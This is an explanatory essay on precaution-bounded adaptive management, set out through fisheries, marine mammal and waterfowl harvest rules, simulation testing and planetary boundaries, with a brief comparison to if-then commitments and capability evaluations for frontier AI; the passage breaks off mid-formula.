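# Precaution-bounded adaptive management and if-then commitments for AI

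## What problem are these designs meant to solve?

Adaptive management is a way of running a system that its managers do not fully understand. They treat each decision as a test, monitor the result and adjust the next decision accordingly. Precaution-bounded (or just "bounded") adaptive management keeps these tests within a limit that managers set in advance, such as a stock size below which fishing must stop. Companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted a related device, the if-then commitment. They promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, they will have certain safeguards in place, and will delay or stop work if they do not. Both designs address an old problem, which a fishery can illustrate.

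### This year's catch

Each year a fisheries manager must decide how many fish the boats may take. She can only estimate how many fish there are, and she knows even less about how many the stock can replace. In some fisheries, a formula agreed in advance, called a harvest control rule, converts the estimate into a permitted catch, but someone still has to choose the formula. Setting the catch too low needlessly reduces crews' income, while setting it too high shrinks the stock, perhaps permanently.

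*Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (Walters, 1986) opens with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. Sockeye spawn in the river, and their surviving offspring return from the sea about four years later. Records from 1939 to 1973 showed the returning stock rising roughly in proportion to the number of spawners, which suggested that boats had been catching too many fish and that more should be left to spawn. Beyond some number, an extra spawner adds too few returning fish to make up for not catching it, but the records included too few years of high spawning to show what that number was.

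Walters drew two curves that both fitted the record but diverged beyond it. An exercise in the book gives a formula for each, with S for spawners and R for returning offspring, both in millions. The first, R = S × exp(1.96 − 0.44S), rises to a peak and then falls. The second, R = S ÷ (0.1237 + 0.1025S), keeps rising, but more and more slowly. At one million spawners the curves predict similar returns, about 4.6 and 4.4 million fish, but at three million they predict about 5.7 and 7.0 million.

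Real returns also vary from year to year. In the exercise, random variation puts a typical good year a third above the curve and a typical bad year a quarter below. With that much noise, a manager who held spawning at one million would need about three hundred years of returns before the gap between the curves reached twice its standard error, compared with about nine years at three million. A cautious policy that keeps the stock at its historical level therefore yields almost no information about what would happen at other levels.

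Some biologists nevertheless opposed letting more fish through when Walters and a colleague proposed it. They argued that fishermen would protest at the lost catch and that basic research could settle the question without disturbing the fishery. Walters conceded that the first objection was serious. He answered the second by pointing out that some of the factors that matter, such as disease on crowded spawning grounds or fish straying into new ones, can be observed only when the whole population is large. Small local studies therefore could not settle the question, however many were done, and the industry would forgo larger harvests while it waited. Walters returned to the case four years later with the ecologist C. S. Holling. Their paper, *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing* (1990), cited analyses that valued a move to a larger sockeye stock at as much as half a billion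 dollars to the fishing industry.

The sockeye experiment required people to fish less, but managers who want to find out how much fishing a stock can bear may have to let people fish more. In *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters reviewed the history of such attempts and concluded that people inevitably overexploit resources, often to the point of collapse. They argued that trial and error was the only way to find the best level of exploitation, but that natural fluctuations hide the first signs of overexploitation until the damage is severe and often irreversible. Canada's Atlantic cod collapsed in the early 1990s. More than twenty years later, Holling and Sundstrom, in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History* (2015), saw only weak signs of recovery, even with fishing banned.

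### Learning by managing

Holling named adaptive management in the 1970s, and he, Bazykin and colleagues launched it with the book *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). They criticised the practice of designing a project first and reviewing its environmental effects afterwards, and thought it a delusion that a thorough enough survey could remove the uncertainty. They argued that people know little about any particular ecosystem compared with what remains unknown, so policies should be designed to allow for surprises and draw some benefit from them.

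Williams and Brown (2013) set out the modern form of the working method in *Adaptive Management*. Managers and stakeholders first agree on objectives, possible actions, rival models of how the system responds, and what to measure. They then repeat a cycle in which they make a decision, monitor the results, compare them with each model's predictions, and use what they learn in the next decision. From time to time, they also review whether the objectives and models are still the right ones.

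Suppose the sockeye manager begins by thinking the two curves equally likely, lets three million fish spawn, and counts seven million returning. That is almost exactly what the second curve predicts. But the noise is so large that, by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence), her confidence in the second curve should rise only from 50 to about 56 per cent. The method therefore depends on repeated counts, which are possible only if the stock survives.

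Adaptive management can be passive or active. In the passive form, managers pick the single model that best fits the data so far, act as if it were true, and re-estimate it when new data arrive. In the active form, they keep considering several models and make decisions partly to learn from the results. The US Department of the Interior (DOI) adopted the same distinction in its technical guide for its agencies. According to the guide's chapter *Other Operational Issues*, learning is a by-product of the passive approach, while managers using the active approach pursue it deliberately and so learn faster.

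Walters and Holling argued that passive adaptive management tends to confound the effects of management with those of the environment. If a manager cuts the catch during a run of bad years and the stock then recovers, nobody can tell whether the cut or the weather caused the recovery. They also argued that it can miss an opportunity when a wrong model and a right one predict the same results as long as managers act on the wrong one. Their example was a 1985 plan to release water into the Florida Everglades in a more natural seasonal pattern, in the hope of bringing back wading birds. The plan rested on the single hypothesis that the birds needed this pattern. If they had in fact declined because marshes at the edge of the system had disappeared, or because one species had moved its nesting to the Carolinas, the plan would fail and the monitoring would not help explain why.

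For active adaptive management, Walters and Holling gave a small table of the long-run value of each choice, with the present policy set at 1.

| | The present stock is already best | A larger stock is best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Let the stock grow, as an experiment | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A manager who averages the possible outcomes should run the experiment unless she thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that the present stock is best, but one who looks only at the worst outcome will not run it, whatever the odds. Walters and Holling thought such risk aversion was hard to justify for someone deciding on the public's behalf, though they admitted that decision theorists had not agreed on a rule to replace it.

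Neither of them thought that experiments are always worthwhile. Walters imagined two models of a stock that recommend the same level of spawning and differ only in what happens if the stock gets very low. In one it recovers, and in the other it collapses irreversibly. A manager should not test which is true, because the answer would not change what she ought to do and the test could destroy the stock. Walters held that a deliberate experiment makes sense only when the best action is in doubt, the choice matters to the outcome, different actions would reveal different things, and no single model is already very probable.

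Walters and Holling also reported that, in calculations for simple harvesting problems, the best choice in any year was either to ignore the uncertainty or to disturb the system fairly dramatically. Small experiments reduced yield and taught little. They added that the risk of experimenting on a single, unique system often outweighs the value of what can be learned, and that the case for experimenting is much stronger when a manager has many similar lakes or populations and can try the new policy on a few of them.

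### Errors that people can survive

Trial and error has worked for most of human history, but Holling and colleagues observed that it works only under certain conditions. The experiment must leave someone to learn from it, it must not irreversibly change its surroundings, and the experimenter must be willing to start again. An error that meets these conditions is recoverable, meaning that people can notice it, repair or absorb the damage, and use what they have learned. An irrecoverable error destroys what they were managing, the people themselves, or their ability to correct the mistake.

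The conditions were already getting harder to meet in 1978. Holling and colleagues observed that engineers can test each part of a nuclear plant until it breaks, but cannot do that with the whole plant. In *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*, Clark, Jones and Holling (1979) borrowed the word "hypotheticality" for the resulting problem, in which policies remain hypotheses because nobody dares run the trials that would test them.

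They also explained why a long run of successful trials can mislead. Some systems recover from any disturbance, so they suit blind experiment well. Others have more than one stable state. Such a system recovers from small disturbances, which makes it look like the first kind, but a slightly larger one pushes it across an unseen boundary into a different state, where it may stay. Clark and colleagues gave the Scottish moors, which were once forested, as an example of an effectively irreversible change. Management can itself move the boundary closer, so that a disturbance the system easily recovered from last year pushes it into a different state this year. By then the record of success may have made the managing institution too rigid to respond in time.

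Whether an error is recoverable therefore depends partly on people. The owners of a dam or a fishing fleet have money and reputations invested in it, and Holling and colleagues noted that they tend to respond to a mistake by spending more to correct it when they should retreat. This can make an error permanent in practice even when it is physically reversible.

A calculation can easily miss all this, as the table of the fishery experiment shows. Changing the 0.5 to zero would represent an experiment that wipes out the stock if the pessimists are right. Simple averaging would still favour that experiment as long as the chance of wiping out the stock was below one half. The average treats the loss of the stock as one low score among others and doesn't account for the fact that no later decision can use the lesson.

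### Precaution, weak and strong

The precautionary principle addresses possible serious harm, and in its weak form it holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a threat. Fisheries needed this principle because, according to *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models*, managers and politicians used uncertainty as a reason to avoid conservation. When scientists gave them a range of estimates, they frequently set quotas from the risky end. The precautionary approach began to make uncertainty a reason for care, though the same account found that this change was more visible on paper than in practice.

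The strong form goes further and forbids any action until somebody has shown it to be safe. Holling and colleagues had met this attitude among people worried about the environment, who believed that nothing must be done until more was known. They called it "living safely". They called the opposite attitude "living dangerously", held by people who put jobs and income first and did not care what happened to birds and insects.

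The weak form is hard to dispute, but a fisheries manager cannot use it to decide how many tonnes to allow. The strong form gives a definite answer, but that answer may never change. Changing it would require evidence that a higher catch is safe, and Walters doubted that anyone could gather such evidence while conservative rules kept the system away from the conditions in question. On the sockeye figures, three centuries of data from a stock held at one million spawners would barely distinguish the two curves. Williams and Brown similarly argued that managers who hold back and hope to learn what they need from natural variation avoid the harm an intervention might do, but may learn little about what it would do.

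Precaution is still reasonable where an error would be irrecoverable, and a fishery manager may accept a smaller catch in such cases without ever learning exactly where the safe limit lies. But she would like to distinguish trials that risk irrecoverable harm from those that risk only recoverable losses, so that she can forbid the first kind and run the second. Holling and colleagues pointed toward this when they asked for policies that would "allow trial-and-error to work again", and bounded adaptive management is one attempt to supply such policies.

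### The same problem in AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most capable existing models. Developers do not choose all of these abilities in advance; they discover many of them by testing the model after training. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network. Developers use them somewhat as fisheries managers use stock surveys, and an evaluation can miss abilities just as a survey can miss fish.

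Developers cannot learn everything about how a more capable model will behave without building and using it. Banning the model until somebody proves it safe could forgo its benefits and block the work that might supply the proof. But a capable enough model might do irreversible harm, and people could not count on surviving a mistake and trying again the first time such harm was possible, which is called the first critical try.

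## How can managers fix a ceiling and still learn beneath it?

A manager who wants to permit only recoverable errors needs a limit she can apply every year, using an imperfect count of the fish. A harvest control rule provides one. A simple version needs only three numbers. The limit reference point is the stock size below which she tries never to let the stock fall. The control point is a larger stock size, at which she starts to reduce the rate of fishing. The maximum rate is the largest share of the stock that boats may take in a year, however plentiful the fish are.

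### From an estimate to a catch

Suppose the limit is 20,000 tonnes, the control point is 40,000 tonnes and the maximum rate is 20 per cent. If scientists estimate the stock at 40,000 tonnes or more, boats may take a fifth of it. If the estimate is 20,000 tonnes or less, they may take nothing. Between those two points the rate rises in a straight line:

rate = 20% × (estimate − 20,000) ÷ 20,000

An estimate of 30,000 tonnes is halfway along the slope, so the permitted rate is half the maximum, or 10 per cent, which comes to 3,000 tonnes.

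| Estimated stock (tonnes) | Permitted rate | Permitted catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 or less | 0% | 0 |
| 25,000 | 5% | 1,250 |
| 30,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 40,000 | 20% | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 |

Because of the slope, the catch falls faster than the stock. When the estimate drops by a quarter, from 40,000 to 30,000 tonnes, the catch drops by more than 60 per cent. The slope also means the manager doesn't have to switch between full fishing and none at a single stock size that she cannot measure exactly.

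*Harvest control rules in modern fisheries management* (Kvamsdal, Eide and colleagues) compares managers who adopt such a rule to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast. Once managers have published the formula, they cannot easily raise the catch for a short-term gain, and they can cite it to defend an unpopular cut. But in all six of the paper's cases, extra provisions weakened the link between the state of the stock and the catch, and managers have also revised rules during crises.

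Many fisheries limit how much the catch may change from year to year, to protect fishing crews' incomes. Kirkwood and Smith, in *Assessing the Precautionary Nature of Fishery Management Strategies*, warn that this can stop managers from reacting quickly enough to a declining stock. In the example, a maximum cut of 15 per cent a year would lower the catch only from 8,000 to 6,800 tonnes when the estimate fell to 30,000. That catch would be more than twice what the slope allows.

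### Why a limit needs a buffer

Because the rule sets the catch from an estimate of the stock, an overestimate can push the stock below its limit even when everybody obeys the rule. Suppose scientists estimate 30,000 tonnes when the true figure is 22,000. The rule permits a catch of 3,000 tonnes, whereas a correct estimate would have permitted only 440. Catching 3,000 tonnes leaves 19,000 before any growth, which is below the limit.

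Real assessments contain errors of this kind. Irwin and Conroy (2013), in *Consideration of reference points for the management of renewable resources*, call the problem partial observability. A survey may be imprecise, or it may be biased, for instance because fish have become easier to catch and so seem more numerous than they are. Irwin and Conroy pair this with partial controllability, meaning that a decision may not have the effect managers intended. For example, boats may take more than the permitted catch.

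Managers allow for such errors with a buffer, the distance between the point where action starts and the point where they expect serious harm. If the limit marks serious harm, the example has a buffer of 20,000 tonnes for the first cuts, which start at 40,000, but none for closing the fishery, which happens only at the limit. Suppose the manager instead closes the fishery at 25,000 tonnes and lets the catch rate rise from zero there to 20 per cent at 40,000. With the mistaken estimate of 30,000, the permitted catch is now 6.7 per cent, or 2,000 tonnes, which reduces the true stock of 22,000 to exactly the limit.

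She could also keep the original slope and apply it to a cautious estimate, perhaps 25,000 tonnes if the scientists' range runs well below 30,000. The catch would then be 1,250 tonnes, leaving 20,750. If the central estimate was right, the higher closure point reduces the crews' catch that year by 1,000 tonnes, and the cautious estimate reduces it by 1,750.

The limit may be a rough guess. Kirkwood and Smith cite a common rule of thumb that sets it at 20 per cent of the spawning stock that would exist without fishing. They call this largely arbitrary when managers apply it across many species, since it may be far too risky for some and needlessly strict for others. They prefer a limit based on the history of the particular stock. They add that a stock below its limit has not necessarily collapsed. The risk of crossing the limit equals the risk of collapse only if the limit is exactly the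 size below which collapse is certain. Managers rarely know that size, so they rarely know how far below the limit a stock can fall before it collapses.

International law adopted this approach in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which covers fish that migrate long distances or live on both sides of the boundary between national waters and the high seas. Annex II requires states to set two kinds of reference point, which Kvamsdal and colleagues describe as levels to avoid and levels to approach. States must keep the risk of passing a limit very low, but they need to meet a target only on average. If a stock falls below its limit or is in danger of doing so, they should act to help it recover. Managers had for many years used the largest sustainable catch as their target, but the annex treats the fishing rate that produces it as a minimum standard for limits.

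Annex II also allows for learning. Where information about a stock is poor, states must set provisional reference points, if necessary by analogy with better-known stocks, so a lack of data does not excuse fishing without a limit. States must then monitor the fishery more closely so that they can revise those points as they learn more.

### Potential biological removal

US law applies a similar idea to whales, dolphins, seals and other marine mammals, many of which die by accident in fishing gear. The government calculates a number of deaths that each population can bear, which it calls the potential biological removal:

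potential biological removal = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

Suppose a survey supports a minimum estimate of 10,000 dolphins, and the population can grow by at most 4 per cent a year. Half of that growth rate is 2 per cent, or 0.02. The recovery factor, which is at most 1, can lower the result further to help a depleted population recover or to allow for errors in the data. With a factor of 0.5, the ceiling is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 100 animals a year.

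The biologist Paul Wade tested the formula on simulated populations in *Calculating Limits to the Allowable Human-Caused Mortality of Cetaceans and Pinnipeds* (1998). He required at least 95 per cent of the populations to stay at or recover to the size at which they add the most animals each year. The formula met this standard when he took the minimum population estimate from low in the survey's range, with about a one-in-five chance of being too high. With a recovery factor of 0.5, it met the standard even when the data contained plausible biases.

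Better information can raise this ceiling without anyone first having to kill more animals. If a second survey confirms the central estimate and narrows the range around it, the minimum estimate goes up. If that minimum rose from 10,000 to 12,000 dolphins, the ceiling would rise from 100 deaths to 120. Kirkwood and Smith describe any strategy as definitely precautionary if it sets lower catches when uncertainty is greater. Such a strategy also gives the industry a reason to pay for surveys.

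### Learning from the duck season

Managers can estimate the size of a population from a survey, but they also want to know how it responds to hunting or fishing. They cannot learn this from a harvest control rule alone, because the rule uses the same formula to set the catch from each new estimate, whether or not that formula suits the stock.

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has tried to learn about the response as well. In 1995 it began setting duck-hunting seasons by a method called adaptive harvest management. Until then managers had generally allowed more hunting when ducks were plentiful and less when they were scarce, so nobody could easily separate the effect of hunting from that of the weather. Williams and Johnson (1995), in *Adaptive Management and the Regulation of Waterfowl Harvests*, proposed that managers agree on a short list of possible seasons, a set of rival models of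 the duck population, a weight for each model based on how much they trust it, and an objective for comparing the seasons.

The list of season options sets the ceiling on hunting. *Duck season regulatory alternatives* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives four options: closed, restrictive, moderate and liberal. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of the four regions managers divide the country into, the restrictive season lasts 30 days with a daily limit of three ducks per hunter, and the liberal season lasts 60 days with a limit of six. Managers choose from this list regardless of what the models predict, so they could not go beyond the liberal season even if they were completely confident in the most optimistic model.

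Ducks are also protected when their numbers are low. Williams and Johnson held that managers must state the smallest population at which they would allow any hunting. They also suggested that each duck shot should count for less when the population is below the goal that Canada, Mexico and the United States have endorsed. The Service adopted an objective of this kind for mallards, its most closely studied ducks. As numbers fall, the calculation leads to stricter seasons and can lead to a closed one.

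*Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests* (Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky, 2002) describes the first five years of the programme. The programme used four models, which combined two views of hunting deaths with two views of breeding. Hunting might add to the deaths from other causes, or fewer birds might die of those causes after a heavy hunting season, making up for some of the loss. Breeding might slow down a little or a lot as the population grew. Managers would allow the least hunting if they believed that hunting deaths were additional and that breeding slowed only a little, and the most if they believed the opposite on both points.

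Each year every model gives a prediction of next year's population. Scientists then survey the birds from the air and give more weight to the models that came closer. The arithmetic is easier to follow with two models. Suppose managers trust them equally, and one predicts 8.0 million mallards while the other predicts 7.0 million. The survey finds 7.8 million, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of a chance difference between prediction and survey, is 0.5 million. If these differences follow the usual bell curve, the relative chance of the survey result under each model is

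exp(−½ × (error ÷ 0.5)²)

where the error is in millions. The first model missed by 0.2 million, which gives 0.92. The second missed by 0.8 million, which gives 0.28. The new weight of the first model is 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 0.28), or about 0.77, so the weights move from 50:50 to about 77:23. Next year's update starts from there, and an equally clear result would move them to about 92:8.

The real weights moved faster. In 1995 each of the four models had a weight of 25 per cent. A year later, the two models in which fewer natural deaths offset hunting deaths had a combined weight of less than 0.01 per cent. By 2000, the model in which hunting deaths added to natural deaths and breeding slowed strongly had a weight of 92 per cent.

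Johnson and colleagues treated these figures with caution. The weights changed faster than they should have because the calculation left out some sources of random variation. In the two-model example, if the true standard deviation were 1.0 million, the same survey would move the weights only to about 57:43. The weights also show only which model is the best of the set, and all of them might be poor. Finally, managers did not assign seasons at random but allowed more hunting in good years than in bad ones, so the effects of hunting were still partly mixed up with those of weather.

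### Would experiments have taught more?

Williams and Johnson had proposed active adaptive management, but in practice the programme was passive. It compared several models, which went further than the passive form Walters and Holling criticised, but no one chose a season in order to tell the models apart.

To calculate what managers lost this way, Johnson and colleagues first put an upper bound on the value of learning. Managers who knew from the start which of the four models was true could expect an average harvest of 1.64 million mallards a year, compared with 1.62 million if they never learned anything and followed the best compromise between the models. Complete knowledge was therefore worth about 20,000 birds a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the harvest, and no experiment could be worth more.

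The gain was so small because the limits left little room for the best policy to differ between models. Managers had only five seasons to choose from at the time, and their objective discouraged hunting when the population was below its goal. Under three of the four models, the compromise policy did as well as perfect knowledge. Under the fourth, in which hunting deaths were additional and breeding slowed little, it gave 1.32 million birds a year instead of 1.42 million. Johnson and colleagues also ran the calculation for hypothetical managers who could set any harvest rate exactly and cared only about the total harvest. For them, complete knowledge was worth about 90,000 birds a year.

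They then worked out the best active policy and compared it with the passive one. The share of birds that hunters could take differed between the two by less than one percentage point on average. They concluded that the passive approach should do nearly as well over the long run. The policies differed mostly when there were fewer than five million birds. The active policy often allowed more hunting then, so the experiment would have harmed the birds when they were scarcest.

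This result does not hold for every population. Under some models of the Fraser River sockeye, a larger stock was very valuable, but managers could test this only by letting the stock grow. The duck calculation assumed that one of the four models was about right, so its estimate of the value of information could not account for outcomes that none of them allowed for. Johnson and colleagues were increasingly concerned that the important uncertainty lay outside the range of past experience, where models that fit the existing data equally well can call for very different harvests.

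The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service has since changed its method for the main mallard population. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes a population model that scientists re-estimate every year from all the data. The Service still weights rival models for some other ducks, such as scaup. In 2026 it also replaced its yearly rulemaking with a memorandum that it will issue every three years, though it still decides harvest levels annually.

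A low count does not by itself lead to a stricter season. The 2026 survey put the mallard population at a 33-year low (Split Reed, *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low*, 2026). According to Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, the Service should still recommend liberal seasons for 2027–28, as it has before, because the models indicate that the present harvest remains sustainable. Scientists quoted in the *Outlook* blame drought and lost wetlands for the decline, and they may well be right. But repeated liberal seasons would be a poor test of that explanation, because Williams and Johnson observed that managers often learn something new when they change rules that have stayed the same for a long time.

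### Testing a rule on simulated fish

Before managers use a rule, they can test it on simulated stocks to estimate how often it will let a stock fall below its limit. This method is called management strategy evaluation. Kirkwood and Smith accept that the only really reliable test is to apply the rule to the real fishery, but a manager with several candidate rules cannot try them all, and a bad one might ruin the stock.

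The test starts with an operating model, a computer simulation of the fish and the fleet. In each simulated year, the operating model produces survey and catch data with realistic errors. A second, usually simpler model then estimates the stock from those data alone, as scientists would have to do. The harvest control rule converts the estimate into a catch, and the operating model removes that catch from the simulated stock and lets the survivors breed. Each run covers several simulated decades, and the analysts repeat the run many times.

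Because the analysts know the true size of the simulated stock, they can count how often it fell below the limit, as well as how much fish the boats caught and how sharply catches varied. They then change the operating model to see whether the rule still works when its assumptions are false, for instance if the fish grow more slowly than scientists think or the survey always overestimates the stock. Scientists tested whale catch procedures this way around 1990.

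*The roles of biological reference points and operational control points* (Cox, Kronlund and Benson, 2013) applied the method to sablefish, a deep-water fish caught off British Columbia. Estimates of reference points there, as elsewhere, changed with the assumptions of the assessment models. This made catch decisions more uncertain and could block the adoption of precautionary rules.

Cox and colleagues responded by distinguishing biological reference points, which define the objective, such as keeping the stock above a certain size, from operational control points, which determine when the rule changes the catch. The two need not be equal. In the invented fishery, the manager could close fishing at 25,000 tonnes to keep the stock above 20,000, choosing 25,000 because it worked in simulations. Irwin and Conroy similarly distinguish targets, which are what managers want to achieve, from triggers,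 which determine when they act.

The sablefish study compared two precautionary rules against a set of objectives that included the industry's short-term economic goals. Both rules were likely to keep the stock from falling below its limit, even when the simulated assessments persistently overestimated the number of fish and how fast they reproduced. The industry preferred the slightly less conservative rule, which avoided short-term losses of about 2.7 to 10 million Canadian dollars a year, or 10 to 50 per cent of the value of the catch at the time. Cox and colleagues report that the work led to the adoption of precautionary procedures.

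The stricter rule looked more careful and would have won on that basis alone, but simulations showed that the other rule could also meet the conservation objective at much less cost to the crews. This result is only as reliable as the sablefish models behind it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Application of the British Columbia Sablefish (Anoplopoma fimbria) Management Procedure* covers the use of such a procedure for the 2025–26 fishing year. In each cycle, managers set or modify the objectives, propose procedures, test them in simulation and choose one to apply each year. They can therefore keep a rule fixed for a time and still revise it between cycles.

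Simulation can also set a ceiling before a fishery has grown large enough to do harm. Kirkwood and Smith describe how the commission that manages Antarctic marine life did this for krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat. The commission capped the yearly catch at a fixed fraction of the estimated stock before fishing began, and used simulations to find a fraction that met two conditions. The spawning stock should have no more than a one-in-ten chance of falling below 20 per cent of its original size within 20 years, and the typical stock over those years should stay at 75 per cent of its original size, to leave food for predators. The commission calculated the fraction that satisfied each condition and adopted the smaller.

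The resulting limits were much higher than the catches of the time, so they did not restrict fishing at first. Kirkwood and Smith admit that the 75 per cent was largely arbitrary. It is halfway between 50 per cent, the figure from a simple model without predators, and 100 per cent, which would leave all the krill to predators. The commission had also begun to monitor penguins, other seabirds and seals, and Kirkwood and Smith expected scientists to refine the figure as they learned more about krill and the animals that eat it.

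### Precautionary in principle and in practice

Kirkwood and Smith mainly warn that a rule may be precautionary in principle but not in practice. Their clearest example comes from unpublished tests of a rule for new fisheries. Each year the rule chose the largest catch that had less than a 10 per cent chance of reducing the stock below 20 per cent of its unfished size. In simulations, the stock frequently fell below that level anyway. This can happen when managers' assessment overestimates the stock, because they use the same assessment to calculate the risk and so underestimate it.

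Testing exposed that failure, but it cannot catch them all. Kirkwood and Smith observe that analysts can almost always think of a state of nature in which a given rule would fail. Analysts therefore have to judge which possibilities are credible enough to test. One proposal is to rank them by evidence, giving most weight to those supported by data on the same species in the same region and less to those known only from other species. Even so, the choice is partly subjective.

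Most tests also leave out human behavior by assuming that the fleet takes the permitted catch, although real fleets may exceed it. If a fishery has too many boats, their owners will press managers to raise the catch, or at least not to cut it. Kirkwood and Smith argue that precaution should therefore cover crews and managers as well as fish. Crews should not be so deep in debt that they cannot afford to fish less for a while, and managers should be able to reverse a decision without long delay or great political difficulty.

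## Can the edge of a safe operating space be found without crossing it?

Fisheries managers rarely know how small a stock can get before it collapses. Scientists who study the whole Earth have the same problem, and they have only one Earth to observe. They try to estimate the Earth's safe operating space, the range of conditions in which a system is unlikely to undergo a harmful shift.

### Boundaries for a planet

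In *Planetary Boundaries* (2009), Rockström, Steffen and colleagues proposed such a space for humanity. They used the Holocene as their reference, the last 10,000 years or so, when a fairly stable climate allowed farming and complex societies to develop. They identified nine processes that could push the planet out of that state, including climate change, ocean acidification, species loss and freshwater use. For each process they looked for a control variable, a measurable quantity that tracks how far the process has gone. One control variable for climate change is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, in parts per million.

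Rockström and colleagues define a threshold as the naturally occurring point on a control variable at which a system changes abruptly, such as the level of warming that commits an ice sheet to melting. A boundary is a number that people choose, at what they judge to be a safe distance from the threshold. Since nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, Rockström and colleagues estimated a zone of uncertainty around it and put the boundary at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide, the zone was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350.

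The size of this buffer is partly a value judgement. Rockström and colleagues said it depends on how much risk people are willing to take, how well the affected societies could cope, and how long people can stay past a boundary before they cross a threshold. They gave numbers for seven of the nine processes and called them rough first estimates.

Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation in California, argued in *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012) that six of these nine boundaries mark no threshold, so any global limit on them is arbitrary. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* notes that biologists have also repeatedly debated whether the idea of a tipping point applies to biodiversity at a global scale.

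Rockström and colleagues had already granted part of this in 2009. They wrote that some processes, such as changes in land use, have no known threshold at the scale of a continent or the planet, but they gave two reasons for setting a boundary anyway. Clearing forests gradually weakens the land's ability to store carbon, which can push the climate towards its own threshold. And many local collapses, of lakes, forests or savannahs, can add up to a global problem.

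These are good reasons for having some limit, but they don't establish where it should be. They also weaken the case for stopping far short of it. If damage rises gradually, going slightly too far does slightly more damage, and people can notice this and turn back. The case for a cautious boundary is strongest for processes with an abrupt threshold, where nobody can safely check whether the boundary is in the right place.

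The original estimate, in 2009, was that humanity had crossed three planetary boundaries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now puts the count at seven of nine in its annual *Planetary Health Check* (2026). The assessment uses three zones, which Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'* compares to traffic lights: green for safe, yellow or orange for increasing risk, and red for a likely risk of severe, irreversible damage. According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four processes, including climate change, are in the high-risk (red) zone and three are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air remain within safe limits globally.

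The 2026 assessment puts the carbon dioxide concentration at 426 parts per million, as Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* reports, and does not treat crossing a boundary as immediate catastrophe. That concentration would have been inside the 2009 zone of uncertainty, well below its upper end. Climate change has a second control variable, the change in the planet's energy balance, which is also far above its boundary. Still, the line between increasing and high risk depends on judgement. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues updated the whole framework in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023). In a passage quoted in Mongabay's *new study shows earth may be past the safe operating space* (2023), they conceded that nobody can define that line sharply and that science still lacks a theory for identifying when rising risk becomes very high.

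The edge can also move. Rockström and colleagues calculated each boundary assuming that people had not crossed any of the others, which is no longer true. On a smaller scale, Scheffer, Barrett and colleagues point out in *Creating a safe operating space for iconic ecosystems* that a level of pollution or harvest that is safe today may be unsafe in a warmer climate. In lakes at risk of harmful cyanobacterial blooms, they suggest that managers would have to cut nutrient concentrations by a third to offset one degree Celsius of warming. A manager who correctly located the edge years ago could therefore cross it without changing anything she does.

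### How steady control can bring the edge closer

Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015), in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, tested a policy of keeping a system steady in three computer models and found that it could make collapse more likely. A careful manager may choose this policy because a large swing might carry the system over the edge. Crews, farmers and water users also like steadiness because it lets them plan.

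Their first model represented Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where phosphorus from sewage and farms builds up in the sediment. In the model, the water stays clear as long as less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters each year. Above 1.84 grams, the lake switches to a murky state with algal blooms. Between these levels, phosphorus cycles back and forth between sediment and water. The simulated manager ran a sewage plant and slightly raised or lowered its discharge to offset recent shocks. This made water quality vary less from year to year but more over periods longer than about six years. The lake also left its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it did without these adjustments.

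Slow swings are more dangerous than quick ones because their effects accumulate. Six yearly shocks of one unit that alternate up and down never take a lake more than one unit from where it started. Three upward shocks followed by three downward ones of the same size take it three units away before it returns. Only the second sequence would cross an edge two units above the starting point.

Engineers know a strict version of this trade-off for linear systems, where responses are proportional to disturbances. A controller that reduces variation at some frequencies must increase it at others. Carpenter and colleagues borrow an engineer's comparison with a box of dirt, where shoveling dirt away from one spot piles it up in another. Ecosystems are not linear, and no equally complete theory exists for them, so Carpenter's team relied on simulation.

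The second model was a fish population that can collapse to a low level if boats take too large a share. In one version, the manager smoothed the environmental shocks directly, which is rarely possible in a real sea. In the other, the manager monitored the catch and adjusted it to keep it steady, as many real managers do. Both kinds of smoothing caused the population to collapse at a lower harvest rate. Steadying the catch did harm by making the swings slower and by slightly raising the average harvest. This adds to Kirkwood and Smith's worry about rules that cap how much a catch may change each year.

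In the third model, cattle grazed on a dry savanna that can turn irreversibly into woodland. The manager cut, burned or poisoned woody plants to keep the supply of grass steady. The grass then collapsed at a lower density of cattle than it did without this control. When the manager instead damped the slow swings in the grass supply and tolerated larger year-to-year swings, the grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density simulated.

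Steady control can also hide the edge. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a threshold, so the effects of one disturbance have not faded when the next arrives. A simple formula shows how strongly this can affect what a manager observes. Suppose a fraction a of any deviation remains after a year, and fresh random shocks with a variance of 1 arrive annually. The long-run variance of the system is then

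variance = 1 ÷ (1 − a²)

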